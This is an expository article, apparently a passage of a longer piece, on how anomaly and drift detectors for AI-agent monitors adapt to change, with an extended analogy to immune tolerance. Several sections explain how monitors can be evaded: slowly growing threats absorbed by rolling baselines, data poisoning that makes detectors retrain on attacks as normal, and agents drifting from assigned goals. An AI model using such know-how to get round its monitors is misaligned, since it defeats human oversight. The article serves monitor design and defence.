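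*Adaptive Monitoring and Real-World Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems* (Shukla, 2025) uses this rule in a monitor for teams of AI agents. The monitor combines about 15 measurements, such as response time, cost and user feedback, into five scores for areas like capability and safety. Each score has its own rolling baseline with a = 0.25, and the monitor flags a score that lies too many standard deviations from its baseline. The monitor updates the baseline before comparing the score with it, which shrinks the measured gap by a quarter. If a score jumps from a baseline of 0 to 4, the baseline moves to 1 and the monitor measures a gap of 3.

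Shukla's monitor also checks the five scores together using the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a combination of scores lies from the average, allowing for how the scores usually vary together. This check can flag a rise in efficiency that comes with a fall in safety, even if neither would be unusual alone. But it also misses gradual changes, because the monitor continuously updates the average and the usual variation.

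Shukla tested the monitor on simulated workflows, with agents that drifted away from their assigned goal.

| Monitor | Time to detect goal drift | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed thresholds | 12.3 s | 4.5% |
| Rolling baselines only | 9.8 s | 2.8% |
| Joint check only | 10.1 s | 3.1% |
| Both | 5.6 s | 0.9% |

Rolling baselines alone account for less than half of the improvement in speed. The low false positive rate also depends on the threshold. A threshold set to catch 95% of all the simulated anomalies gave a false positive rate of 7.5%, compared with 18.6% for fixed thresholds. Shukla also collected 8,400 events from a real office assistant and had two people label the anomalies, but gives no separate error rates for those events. The paper's summary of the time saved over fixed thresholds, 2.3 to 3.9 seconds across anomaly types, is inconsistent with the 6.7 seconds in its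 own table. Rolling baselines look promising for agents, but these results come from drift that Shukla designed.

The cloud provider AWS already recommends this kind of updating in *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies*. Customers should first build a baseline from two to four weeks of data on each agent, including how often it picks each tool and how often it hands a task to a person. They should then refresh the baseline on a rolling window, weekly for agents that developers are still changing and monthly or less often for stable ones. AWS warns that a baseline frozen at deployment "will eventually flag every day as anomalous". It says updates should reflect legitimate changes while keeping the detector sensitive to real anomalies, but it gives no procedure for separating the two before recent data enters the baseline.

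Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes a service with three layers. Lightweight statistical detectors flag unusual sessions, a reasoning step assesses whether those sessions are dangerous, and a closer analysis examines individual tool calls. The service analyses logs after the fact, so it doesn't slow the agent down but can't stop an action. The overview doesn't explain how or when the first layer's baseline for ordinary sessions changes, so a customer can't tell whether a month of slightly odd behaviour would make the same behaviour look ordinary the next month.

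### Detectors that never update

A developer can also train a detector once and leave it unchanged. In *Trajectory Guard*, Advani (2026) trained a small neural network on 5,752 examples of agents completing tasks correctly. One part of the network learns which plans suit which tasks, and another learns to reproduce valid sequences of steps. A plan gets a high anomaly score if it doesn't suit the task or if the network reproduces it badly. In one test case, an agent managing a customer's phone contract suddenly searched for new apps to download.

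Advani reports F1 scores, which combine recall with precision, the share of alarms that are correct:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

On test sets with roughly equal numbers of good and bad plans, F1 was 0.88 for plans written in ordinary language and 0.94 for plans written as tool calls. GPT-5 had made the bad plans by inserting one to three wrong steps into good ones. On two outside collections of agent failures, recall was 0.86 and 0.92. Those collections contained no normal plans, so the false positive rate couldn't be measured on them. The figures for the mixed test set imply a false positive rate of about 5%, or roughly 500 false alarms in 10,000 tasks. The detector takes 32 milliseconds per plan on a graphics processor, at least 17 times faster than the language models Advani compared it with. It does worse on plans with more than ten steps.

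In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a language model with 4 billion parameters on labelled examples from a set of about 63,000, half of them faulty. Because it learns from labelled examples, TrajAD is closer to a classifier than to an anomaly detector, despite its name. It is meant to detect failed tasks, wasted steps, and agents that carry on when a task is impossible or already finished. Its F1, averaged over normal and faulty cases, was 0.82, compared with 0.70 for the same model without the extra training. It identified the exact step where things went wrong in 54% of cases, while none of the models without the extra training reached 10%.

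Liu and colleagues also tested a version on household-robot tasks after training it without any examples of them. Its F1 was 0.83, almost the same as for the version that had seen such tasks, but the share of errors it located exactly fell from 53% to 38%. This suggests that a fixed detector can cope with some new uses, perhaps because a pointless loop looks much the same in different kinds of task. But the experiment tested a new type of task at a single point in time. Neither study follows a detector through months of use or through an update to the agent, which is where blind updating is supposed to help. One clear advantage of a fixed detector is that bad recent data cannot alter it.

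### What can change

Informed updating needs a more exact definition of the two kinds of change that make up concept drift. Let x be the input to a monitor, such as a record of an agent's actions, and let y be the correct label, harmful or harmless. The probability of getting a particular input with a particular label is

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y|x)

P(x) is how common each kind of input is, and P(y|x) is the probability that a given label is correct for a given input. A new payment tool changes P(x) because payment records start to appear. A new assignment that makes it acceptable for an agent to open the payroll file changes P(y|x).

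*Time to Retrain?* (Pham, Premkumar and colleagues, 2024) calls a change in P(x) alone "data drift" and a change in P(y|x) "concept drift". Many other researchers call both "concept drift", describing the first as "virtual" and the second as "real". Virtual drift can still harm a monitor. If the new payment records fall in a region where the monitor had little training data, it may classify them poorly even though the rule that determines the correct labels hasn't changed.

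Changes also differ in how they arrive. Korycki and Krawczyk (2020), in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, list four patterns, which might look like this in an agent's records:

| Pattern | How the change arrives | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden | All at once | The payment tool goes live on Monday |
| Incremental | Through many intermediate stages | Coding tasks get slightly longer every week |
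| Gradual | Old and new alternate, with the new becoming more common | Employees move to a new filing system one by one |
| Recurring | An earlier pattern returns | Tax work comes back each spring |

An average over all traffic can also hide a change that affects only a small part of it, so a developer may need a separate test for each tool or type of task.

### Counting errors

The Drift Detection Method, or DDM, which Gama and colleagues introduced in their 2004 paper, assumes that someone supplies the correct label after each verdict. It keeps a running error rate p over the n cases so far, along with its standard deviation,

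s = √(p(1 − p)/n)

and remembers the values p_min and s_min from the moment when p + s was lowest. When p + s reaches p_min + 2s_min, the method issues a warning and starts storing cases. When it reaches p_min + 3s_min, the method declares a drift and trains a new classifier on the stored cases alone. If the error rate falls back after a warning, the method treats the warning as a false alarm.

Suppose reviewers have checked 2,000 of a monitor's verdicts and found 5% wrong. Then s is about 0.0049, the warning level is about 6.0% and the drift level is about 6.5%. If the monitor then starts making errors on 15% of new cases, the warning comes after about 100 cases and the drift signal after about 210. The new monitor has to learn from the roughly 110 cases in between. If reviewers had checked 20,000 verdicts at the same 5% error rate before the change, the drift signal would take about 630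 cases, because the longer history dilutes the new errors.

In tests by Gama and colleagues, DDM helped some classifiers much more than others. On one artificial dataset with an abrupt change, a neural network finished with an error rate of 49% without DDM and 2% with it. A perceptron, which is linear like most probes, only improved from 13% to 12%, probably because it was already adapting to the change well enough on its own. On real price data from an Australian electricity market, a decision tree trained on the stretch of data that DDM selected had a 10% error rate on the final day, compared with 19% when trained on all the data and 12.5% when trained on the last year.

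An electricity price forecast can be checked against the actual price within half an hour. For a monitor of AI agents, each label takes a reviewer's time, and reviewers mostly look at cases the monitor has flagged. Labels on flagged cases reveal false alarms but not the harm the monitor missed. To estimate how much it misses, reviewers also need to check a random sample of unflagged cases. If one unflagged case in 1,000 is harmful, a sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing no harmful cases.

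### Comparing old and recent cases

A developer without labels can still check whether the monitor's output has changed. One method, ADWIN (adaptive windowing), works on any stream of numbers between 0 and 1, such as a 1 for each flagged case and a 0 for every other case. Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, designed it so that users don't have to guess how fast the data will change. ADWIN keeps a window of recent values and tries splitting it at different points into an older and a newer part. If the averages of the two parts differ by more than a limit ε, it drops the older part. The window therefore grows while the data is stable and shrinks after a change.

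For an older part with n₀ cases and a newer part with n₁, the basic limit is

ε = √( ln(4n/δ) / (2m) ), where n = n₀ + n₁ and 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁

If the average hasn't changed, the chance that ADWIN wrongly cuts the window at any one step is at most δ. With 1,000 cases in each part of the window and δ = 0.05, n is 2,000 and m is 500. The natural logarithm of 160,000 is 11.98, so ε = √(11.98/1,000), or about 0.11.

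A monitor that normally flags 2% of cases would therefore have to start flagging about 13% before ADWIN reacted. ADWIN would miss a rise from 2% to 10%, or from 20 alarms to 100 per 1,000 cases. Extending the history to 100,000 older cases, with 1,000 new ones, only lowers the limit to 0.09. ADWIN would detect the rise to 10% once the older and newer parts each held about 2,000 cases.

The basic limit is so wide because it has to hold for any values between 0 and 1, including a flag rate of 50%, where chance variation is greatest. Bifet and Gavaldà also give a version that uses the variance σ² measured in the window:

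ε = √( 2σ² ln(2n/δ) / m ) + 2 ln(2n/δ) / (3m)

In the example, the flag rate over both parts is 6%, so σ² is 0.06 × 0.94, or 0.056. The limit is 0.050 + 0.015, or about 0.066, so the rise from 2% to 10% now triggers a cut. The improvement is greatest for rare events, because their variance is low, and most monitors flag few cases. However, the square-root term relies on a normal approximation, so the guarantee is no longer strict. The test also still misses small changes, such as a rise from 1% to 5% with windows of this size.

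An ordinary two-sample test is far more sensitive. It asks how often two samples from the same source would differ this much by chance. For flag rates p₁ and p₂ in two samples, with p the rate in both together, the usual statistic is

z = (p₂ − p₁) / √( p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) )

For rates of 2% and 10% in samples of 1,000, z is about 7.5. Anything beyond 1.96 counts as a change at the 5% level, so a rise from 2% to 3.5% would be enough. Other two-sample tests compare more than an average. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, for example, finds the score where the share of cases below it differs most between the two samples. With 1,000 cases in each, a difference of about 6 percentage points counts as a change. The test can detect a shift in the monitor's scores even if none has yet crossed the threshold.

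The 5% error rate, however, applies to a single test planned in advance. A developer who runs an independent test every day for 30 days has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) evaluated a test that many companies use, a z-test on a rolling window repeated after every new observation, and found that it raised a false alarm on 75% of streams in which nothing had changed.

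### Betting against no change

Some statistical tests limit the chance of a false alarm no matter how often the results are checked. They work like a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed. The tester starts with one unit of imaginary money and stakes some of it on each new observation, at odds that are fair if the claim is true. In a fair game, a gambler who can't go into debt has at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever turning one unit into 100. So if nothing has changed, an alarm set at 100 units has at most a 1% chance of ever going off.

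Li applied this to language models that grade the answers of other language models. When the grades fall, either the answers have got worse or the grader has changed, and the company that runs the product has to find out which. Li set aside 200 answers with human grades and had the current grader re-score one of them, chosen at random, after every five new cases. Each re-scoring multiplies the money by

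1 + λ(g₀ − g)

where g is the gap between the grader's score and the human one, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and g₀ is the average gap at the start. The stake λ may depend only on earlier results. This version of the bet makes money when the grader becomes harsher, and a mirror-image version covers a more lenient one.

In Li's main dataset, the grader scored five qualities, which required ten bets. To keep the total chance of a false alarm at 10%, each bet has to reach 100 units. Suppose g₀ is 0.50, every new gap is 0.45 and λ is 1. The money then grows by 5% with each re-scoring and passes 100 units after 95 re-scorings, or 475 cases.

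The test raised a false alarm in two of 60 runs without any change, well within the 10% limit. When Li replaced the grader with a newer, slightly more lenient model, the test detected the change in all 60 runs, with a median delay of about 500 cases. On a second dataset, it detected the change in 50 of 60 runs. With only 50 human-graded answers and a re-scoring every 20 cases, detection on the main dataset fell to 4 of 60 runs. The guarantee limits false alarms but does not ensure that the test will detect a real change.

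The human-graded answers never change, so only a change in the grader can alter the gap. If the developer runs a second test on new answers, comparing the two can show whether the product or the grader changed. However, the result depends on which test raises its alarm first. When there were too few stored answers and the grader suddenly became harsher, the test on new answers usually raised its alarm first, and the method wrongly identified the product as the cause in 48 of 60 runs.

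A bet that starts long before a change may have lost most of its money by the time the change comes. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) describes a remedy called an e-detector, which opens a new one-unit bet at every time step. The guarantee then limits how often false alarms occur on average, instead of the chance of ever having one.

These guarantees also depend on a correct description of "no change". Li's test meets this condition almost by design because it draws at random from a fixed set, but live traffic rarely meets it. If an agent handles invoices on weekdays and backups at weekends, its records change every Saturday even though nothing new has happened. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) ran e-detectors on real forecasting data, and they raised an alarm in all 135 runs at every threshold tried. The same study found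 that the automatic response to the alarms caused the damage, and that no existing method limits the harm from responding to a false alarm.

### What unlabelled cases can't reveal

Suppose a company allows its agent to email customer lists to an outside contractor until 30 June, when the contract ends. On 1 July the agent sends the same kinds of list to the same address. Those emails are now leaks, but the records look exactly as they did in June, so the monitor gives them the same scores and flags the same share.

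No unlabelled test can detect a change in P(y|x) that leaves P(x) the same, however much data it has. The test's result depends only on the inputs, so it raises an alarm no more often than it would if nothing had changed. Pham and colleagues likewise note that drift detectors that use no labels find a change in P(y|x) only when P(x) happens to change at the same time.

CDSeer tries to reduce the number of labels needed. It groups recent cases into clusters, asks experts to label a sample from each cluster (at most about 1% of the cases), and applies those labels to similar cases nearby. It then trains a second classifier, called the inspector, on the labeled cases. A test such as DDM tracks how often the inspector and the original classifier disagree. On data from the telecoms company Ericsson, CDSeer's precision was 57% higher than that of an earlier method, with 99% fewer labels.

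In the contractor example, the experts would label some of the July emails as leaks, and the inspector would learn from those labels and disagree with the old monitor more often. But the experts would need to know that the contract had ended. Spreading labels also assumes that similar cases deserve the same label, but an attacker who disguises a harmful request tries to make it resemble harmless ones.

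### Telling an attack from an honest change

A drift alarm shows that the data has changed, but not whether the change is harmless. The flag rate might rise from 2% to 10% because the agent has a new payment tool, or because someone has begun using the agent to steal data. ADWIN would react the same way in both cases. AWS advises customers to compare anomalies with the dates of software releases. This can explain many alarms, but a release can also make an attack harder to notice, since people expect unusual behaviour that week.

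Informed updating learns from the cases that set off the alarm. The Drift Detection Method (DDM), for example, discards the old classifier and trains a new one on data from the warning onwards. If an attack caused the alarm, the new classifier learns to recognise it when reviewers label that data correctly, but learns to treat it as normal when the developer assumes that recent behaviour is normal.

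Korycki and Krawczyk studied attackers who feed false data into a stream to imitate or hide drift. An attacker can insert individual corrupted cases, which make it harder for a classifier to adapt to a real change, or groups of cases that fit together like a genuine new pattern. Such groups can set off a false drift alarm, and methods that look for isolated outliers tend to miss them.

Korycki and Krawczyk's detector uses a restricted Boltzmann machine, a small neural network that learns a compressed description of recent cases and their labels and then tries to reconstruct new ones. The detector signals a drift when the trend in its reconstruction errors changes. To protect against false data, it limits how far extreme cases can move the network's weights and switches off inputs that look corrupted.

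They tested it on 12 data streams, including records of network intrusions and attacks by hijacked devices. In one experiment they mislabeled 5% to 25% of the cases, and in another they inserted 10 to 100 artificial patterns of 250 cases each. The new detector ranked first among six on every stream in both experiments. The size of its lead is hard to interpret, because they define their measure as a loss of performance but treat higher values as better. Their accuracy curves for the mislabeling experiment support the ranking, because the new detector's accuracy never fell sharply, even when a quarter of the labels were wrong.

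Korycki and Krawczyk's method assumes that a real change becomes steadily more common, while an attacker's false data comes in bursts and makes up a small part of the stream. If an attacker slowly increased the share of false data, it would look like a real change. Their tests didn't include such an attack. The wrong labels were random, and the artificial patterns came from a standard program that wasn't designed to fool this particular detector.

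*Learn to Adapt* (Kuppa and Le-Khac, 2022) describes an attacker who controls some of the sensors in an industrial plant and changes their readings gradually, so that the intrusion detector records them as normal and later retrains on them. The attacker knows the training data and the features the detector uses, but not its design or when it retrains.

Kuppa and Le-Khac train a network to place similar cases close together, then measure how far a new case lies from each known class. They also compare whole groups of new cases with the known classes, because false data can look normal case by case but odd as a group. When enough cases fit no known class, the method creates a new one for them. Kuppa and Le-Khac report accurate and robust results on network intrusions and on traffic from hackers' control servers. Creating a new class keeps unfamiliar cases from being absorbed into the old picture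 of normal, but a person still has to decide whether the new class is an attack or a new use of the system.

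## How does the immune system stay tolerant of a changing body?

The immune system also has to tell harmful changes from harmless ones, without a reviewer to label the cases. Pathogens evolve, while the body changes through growth, pregnancy and new gut bacteria. In immunology, tolerance means the absence of an immune attack on something, above all on the body's own tissues. Four of the mechanisms that produce tolerance have rough counterparts in a monitor.

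| Immune system | Monitor |
|---|---|
| The thymus deletes T cells that react to the body | A developer screens a detector against known-normal data |
| A T cell needs a second signal before it responds | An alarm needs independent evidence |
| A cell raises its activation threshold under repeated weak stimulation | A developer adjusts the alarm threshold |
| Regulatory T cells suppress other T cells | A separate component suppresses alarms |

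These analogies can suggest questions to ask about a monitor, but a result in mice is not evidence about how any AI monitor will behave.

### Random receptors

T cells are white blood cells, and each one carries many copies of a single receptor. The receptor binds certain peptides (short protein fragments) that other cells display on their surfaces, held by MHC molecules. Some T cells kill infected cells. Others, called helper T cells, support other immune cells, including the B cells that produce antibodies.

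Each new T cell builds its receptor by joining gene segments at random. This process could produce more than 10¹⁵ different receptors, according to *Immune tolerance* (Karlsson Hedestam and Kämpe, 2025), the Nobel Committee's scientific background to that year's prize in medicine. *Diversity, Equality, and Inclusion in the naïve T Cell Receptor Repertoire* (Sodi, Cowley and colleagues, 2026) estimates that an adult has at least 100 million different receptors. With so many, some will bind peptides from a virus the body has never met, and in this respect T cells resemble an anomaly detector. But random joining also produces receptors that bind the body's own peptides, or self-peptides.

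### Screening in the thymus

New T cells mature in the thymus, an organ in the chest, where they go through two tests. A cell dies if its receptor can't bind any of the self-peptides and MHC molecules on display, because such a receptor would be useless. It also dies if its receptor binds one of them too strongly. *Theories and Quantification of Thymic Selection* (Yates, 2014) reviews measurements of both steps. About 75 to 80% of cells fail the first test. Most studies find that between 20 and 50% of the remaining cells survive the second, and only about 5% or fewer get through both. Immunologists call this screening central tolerance. Peripheral tolerance covers the mechanisms that act after a T cell leaves the thymus.

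The second test can only detect a reaction to proteins that are present in the thymus, and some proteins, such as insulin, are normally made in other organs. Specialised thymic cells solve this by switching on genes that normally work in those organs. *AIRE's Complex Role Beyond Promiscuous Gene Expression* (Peterson, 2025) reports that these cells together express up to 85% of all protein-coding genes, compared with 60 to 65% in most tissues. A protein called AIRE (autoimmune regulator) switches on about 3,000 to 4,000 of these genes. Two research groups identified the AIRE gene in 1997 through a rare inherited disease in which the immune system attacks several of the body's glands. In 2002, Mark Anderson, Christophe Benoist and Diane Mathis explained what the protein does in the thymus.

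No single thymic cell displays the whole range of proteins. Only a small fraction of these cells make insulin, and they make little of it, but this is enough to delete T cells that would attack the pancreas. Peterson reports that when researchers removed insulin from these cells in mice, tolerance broke down and the insulin-producing tissue became inflamed. In people, a variant of the insulin gene that reduces its activity in the thymus is associated with type 1 diabetes. Tolerance can therefore fail when one protein is missing from the screening, even if thousands of others are covered.

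The body also changes after a T cell has passed screening in the thymus. *Population and single-cell genomics reveal the Aire dependency, relief from Polycomb silencing* points out that the thymus has to display the self-peptides a T cell might meet at any time in its life. Thymic cells can display proteins that the rest of the body hasn't started to make, because they carry the same genome as other cells. This early display matters because the thymus produces fewer T cells with age, so most of an adult's T cells probably descend from cells screened early in life.

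A developer can screen a monitor by running it on stored harmless cases and rejecting any version that flags too many. But the stored cases can't cover an agent's future behaviour the way a genome encodes the body's proteins, so the developer has to repeat the screening as new uses appear. The thymus can discard millions of immune cells because millions remain, whereas a developer using a probe has only one detector and, after rejecting it, has to fit another before monitoring can continue.

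### How broad should a detector be?

A mouse has about 50 million killer T cells that have not yet responded to anything. One variety of MHC molecule could display about 10 billion different peptides. Even if no two cells responded to the same peptide, each receptor would have to respond to 200 peptides to cover them all. Receptors therefore need some breadth, but a broad receptor is more likely to bind a self-peptide and fail the screening.

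Yates describes a simple model of this trade-off. Let r be a receptor's cross-reactivity, the probability that it responds to a randomly chosen peptide, and let N be the number of self-peptides in the thymus. A T cell survives the second test only if it responds to none of them. The probability of that is

f = (1 − r)^N ≈ e^(−rN)

If R cells enter the test, fR survive. The probability that none of the survivors responds to a particular foreign peptide is

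P = (1 − r)^(fR) ≈ e^(−rfR)

This probability is lowest when rf is highest. Since rf is about r·e^(−rN), its derivative with respect to r is e^(−rN)(1 − rN), which is zero when r = 1/N. The best cross-reactivity, r, is therefore about 1/N, where N is the number of self-peptides.

Suppose the thymus displays 10,000 self-peptides and 100,000 different T cells enter the test.

| Cross-reactivity | Share of cells deleted | Cells left | Chance of missing a foreign peptide |
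|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 10% | 90,484 | 40% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% | 36,786 | 2.5% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 99.3% | 673 | 71% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.995% | about 5 | 99.5% |

The narrowest receptors mostly survive but miss many pathogens. The broadest would detect almost anything, but hardly any of them get through the screening.

At the best value of r, f is 1/e, so 63% of cells should die in the second test, whatever the value of N. Most experiments have found that 50 to 80% die, although one study put the figure as low as 10% for cells becoming helper T cells. The agreement is encouraging, but a single matching percentage can't establish that evolution optimised this quantity.

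The model also assumes that all receptors are equally broad, that a cell has the same threshold in the thymus as elsewhere, and that the thymus displays every self-peptide. When José Borghans and Rob De Boer dropped the last assumption, they found that the best receptors are narrower than the model predicts, because a broad receptor is more likely to react to a self-peptide that the thymus doesn't display.

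For a monitor, N would be the number of distinct kinds of harmless behaviour. Some algorithms modelled on the thymus generate random detectors and discard any that flag normal activity. As the harmless behaviour becomes more varied, each detector has to be narrower, so the monitor needs more of them. In the biological model, missing fewer than 5% of foreign peptides takes roughly ten cells for every self-peptide. The formula doesn't apply to an ordinary linear probe, whose weights are learned from labelled examples, not set at random.

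### The cells that escape

The thymus doesn't delete every T cell that reacts to the body's own proteins. *Lymphopenia-Induced Proliferation in Aire-Deficient Mice Helps to Explain Their Autoimmunity* reports that in mice engineered to carry T cells against an added self-protein, the thymus deleted 75 to 97% of those cells, and only if the AIRE gene was intact. One research group has proposed that up to 4% of killer T cells outside the thymus are specific for self-peptides, according to *CD8+ T cell self-tolerance permits responsiveness but limits tissue damage*.

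A comparison of men and women also suggests that deletion is incomplete. *Cross-Reactivity of TCR Repertoire* reports that killer T cells specific for one Y-chromosome peptide are only three times rarer in men than in women. Only men make proteins from the Y chromosome, so complete deletion would leave them with no T cells against those proteins. Sodi and colleagues reviewed the wider evidence in 2026 and found surprisingly little sign that deletion leaves functional "holes" in the range of receptors.

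Leaving some self-reactive T cells alive may be useful, because a receptor that binds a self-peptide may also bind a peptide from a virus. Stricter deletion would therefore leave more pathogens undetected. *Cross-Reactivity of TCR Repertoire* argues that evolution has favoured avoiding such gaps, even though autoimmune disease affects about 1% of people. The surviving cells are also less responsive than others. In the same research, T cells specific for a pool of six self-peptides did not multiply in response to those peptides, while cells specific for six foreign peptides multiplied strongly. Something other than deletion must have restrained the self-specific cells.

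### A second signal

In 1987, Marc Jenkins and Ronald Schwartz found that binding a peptide isn't enough to activate a T cell. The cell also needs a second signal, called co-stimulation. Without it, the T cell doesn't respond and stays unresponsive afterward, a state known as anergy. Later researchers traced one such signal to CD28, a T cell protein that binds either of two proteins, CD80 and CD86, on the cell displaying the peptide.

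*Immunological Paradigms, Mechanisms, and Models* (Grossman, 2019) recounts two influential theories of what determines whether the second signal appears. Charles Janeway proposed in 1989 that it depends on molecular patterns common in microbes but absent from the body. This explained why laboratory injections of a foreign protein often produced few antibodies unless researchers added bacterial material, a practice Janeway called "the immunologists' dirty little secret". Polly Matzinger later argued that the main trigger is tissue damage. In both theories, a T cell can meet the same peptide and respond or not depending on what else is happening nearby.

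A monitor could follow a similar rule and raise an alarm only when a second source of evidence supports the first. The monitor in the earlier example flagged 43 of 100 harmful conversations and 99 of 9,900 harmless ones. If a second monitor had the same error rates but made its errors independently, requiring both to flag a conversation would reduce false alarms from 99 to about one, but it would also reduce correct alarms from 43 to about 18. Two probes that read the same activations would probably make many of the same errors, so false alarms would fall by much less. A log of the agent's network connections would be a more independent source.

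Copying the T cell more closely would be risky. A T cell that receives the first signal without the second becomes less likely to respond in future. A monitor built this way would become less likely to flag cases similar to an unconfirmed alarm, even if the second source had failed to detect the harm.

The second signal also helps delete self-reactive T cells in the thymus. *B7-CD28 co-stimulation modulates central tolerance via thymic clonal deletion and Treg generation* reports that more of these cells survived in mice that lacked CD80 and CD86, the molecules that provide the signal. When the researchers moved T cells from these mice into normal ones, the recipients developed a more severe autoimmune disease of the nervous system than recipients of ordinary T cells did. Removing the second signal can therefore weaken tolerance, even though the requirement for it restrains mature T cells.

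### Tuning

In 1992, Zvi Grossman and William Paul proposed that a T cell's activation threshold is adjustable. Self-peptides often stimulate T cells too weakly to activate them. Grossman and Paul proposed that these weak signals temporarily raise the threshold (DeFranco, 2018, *Multilayer Control of B Cell Activation by the B Cell Antigen Receptor*). They called this tuning.

Grossman describes two opposing sets of molecules inside the cell. Stimulation increases both excitation, which pushes the cell towards activation, and de-excitation, which holds it back. The cell activates when excitation exceeds de-excitation by enough. Excitation can rise faster, so a sudden strong signal activates the cell, while a steady one gives de-excitation time to catch up. *An integrative systems biology view of host-pathogen interactions* explains that de-excitation also fades more slowly, so some of it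 remains when the next signal arrives.

Suppose de-excitation settles at the level of a cell's usual stimulation, and the cell activates when excitation exceeds de-excitation by at least 5 units. A jump to 18 will activate a cell used to a signal of 10, but not one used to 14, which needs a signal of at least 19. If the second cell's usual signal fell back to 10, its threshold would gradually return to 15.

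This works much like a rolling baseline, and a threat that grows slowly enough may likewise never activate the cell.

B cells provide some of the clearest evidence. Christopher Goodnow and colleagues engineered mice whose B cells recognised lysozyme, a protein the mice also made themselves. The B cells reduced the number of one type of receptor on their surfaces and became profoundly unresponsive. Later work found that normal B cells also reduce this receptor, and that cells that react more strongly to the body reduce it more. DeFranco suggests that this unresponsiveness, called anergy, is the far end of a continuous range of tuning. Milder forms reverse quickly when the self-protein disappears, while deeper ones take longer. Tuned B cells may still respond to a virus, because its surface carries many copies of a single protein, which can stimulate a second type of receptor that the cells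 keep.

Tuning might even partly replace deletion. Yates describes a model by Almut Scherer and colleagues in which each T cell sets its threshold according to the strongest self-peptide it meets in the thymus. Only cells with uselessly high thresholds die. This system detects more pathogens than ordinary deletion when there are few different receptors compared with self-peptides, but the advantage disappears when receptors greatly outnumber self-peptides, as they probably do in mice and humans.

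Adjusting a monitor's alarm threshold is the obvious counterpart, but it is usually less selective. Each T cell tunes itself to the peptides its own receptor binds, so when one cell adapts to a liver protein, other cells don't become less sensitive to influenza. Most probes have a single threshold, so raising it to reduce the payment alarms in the earlier example would also let through more log deletions. Separate thresholds for each tool or type of task would be closer to what T cells do.

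### A test of tuning on its own

In a healthy animal, deletion, tuning and suppression happen together, so tuning's contribution is hard to measure. *The Impact of T Cell Intrinsic Antigen Adaptation on Peripheral Immune Tolerance* (Singh, Chen and Schwartz, 2006) reports an experiment designed to isolate it. The mice had no T cells of their own and made a pigeon protein, cytochrome c, throughout their bodies, so for them it was a permanent self-protein. They then received between one and three million helper T cells, all with the same receptor for that protein.

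The T cells multiplied rapidly, then tuned themselves within about a week. When the researchers stimulated them again in the laboratory, they produced about 91% less interleukin-2, a molecule that promotes T cell growth, than cells that had never met the protein. Any tolerance in these mice had to come from tuning, because Singh and colleagues ruled out the other mechanisms. The cells survived for the rest of the animals' lives, which ruled out deletion. They also lacked the marker of regulatory T cells and did not stop a second batch of T cells from multiplying during its first three days.

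The tuning wasn't enough, because the T cells still helped B cells make antibodies against DNA and other components of the animals' own cells. All 22 mice tested after the fourth week had such antibodies. Swelling appeared in some joints, and within two months up to 80% of the mice scored above 5 on an arthritis scale that runs to 56. The disease was mild and didn't seriously affect feeding or movement. Mice that lacked the pigeon protein didn't develop it.

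The T cells might have done all the damage in the first few days, before they were fully tuned. To test this, the researchers used mice that also lacked B cells and waited 48 days before adding 25 million B cells. Even after this long tuning, the T cells still helped the new B cells produce antibodies, provided the B cells made the pigeon protein. In a related test with a 28-day wait, arthritis appeared, but only after more than 80 days and in a milder form.

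Singh and colleagues then repeated the transfer in mice that made the protein and also had a normal population of T cells.

| Mice | Tuning of the injected T cells | Antibodies against the animal's own cells | Arthritis |
|---|---|---|---|
| No other T cells | Interleukin-2 down 91% | Present | Mild, mostly within two months |
| No other T cells, B cells added later | Already established | Present | Later and milder |
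| Normal T cells | Interleukin-2 down 85% | Not detected | None after 120 days |

Tuning was about equally strong with and without other T cells, so it can't account for the difference in disease. In the normal mice, the injected cells multiplied only about fivefold, and their number then fell by about 3.5% a day. On day four, 0.6% of them were releasing interferon-gamma, a molecule that drives immune attacks, compared with 11% in the mice without other T cells.

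How the normal T cells did this is unclear. Preliminary tests suggested that regulatory T cells alone were not responsible, and the researchers thought competition between T cells for something they need to survive was a more likely explanation. Tolerance was probably harder to achieve than usual because the experiment used a single receptor that binds its target strongly and a protein present in every B cell. The experiment also did not prove that the antibodies caused the arthritis, since serum from sick mice did not pass on the disease.

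The tuned cells had mostly lost the ability to multiply, but they kept enough of their other functions to cause harm. A monitor can have a loosely similar problem if several programs use its score. For example, a developer might raise the alarm threshold because a new tool causes too many false alarms. Reviewers would then receive fewer alerts, but a program that suspends accounts based on the raw score would keep doing so.

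### Cells that suppress other cells

In 1969, Yasuaki Nishizuka and Teruyo Sakakura removed the thymus from mice three days after birth, and the mice developed autoimmune disease. This was surprising because the thymus produces T cells, so removing it might be expected to weaken immune attacks. In the 1970s, researchers proposed that "suppressor" T cells restrain other T cells, but they had no reliable way to identify the suppressors. Research on these cells collapsed after gene sequencing showed that a stretch of DNA thought to be central to them did not exist.

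In 1995, Shimon Sakaguchi's group took helper-type T cells from healthy mice, removed those that carried a surface protein called CD25, and injected the rest into mice without T cells. The recipients developed autoimmune disease in the thyroid, stomach, joints and other organs. If the researchers added the CD25-carrying cells back soon enough, the mice stayed healthy. The cells they had removed are now called regulatory T cells.

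The second part of the discovery came from a strain of mice called scurfy, which appeared by chance at a US government laboratory in the 1940s. Males with the mutation developed a fatal autoimmune disease. Mary Brunkow and Fred Ramsdell narrowed the search to a region of the X chromosome with about 20 genes and examined them one by one. In the last gene they found two extra letters of DNA, which cut the gene's protein short. They named the gene Foxp3, and adding working copies of it prevented the disease.

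Brunkow, Ramsdell and collaborators then found mutations in the human version, FOXP3, in boys with IPEX, a rare autoimmune disease that is fatal at a young age without a stem cell transplant. In 2003, Sakaguchi's group connected the two lines of research by showing that Foxp3 is active in regulatory T cells and can turn ordinary helper-type cells into regulatory ones. Sakaguchi, Brunkow and Ramsdell shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine for this work.

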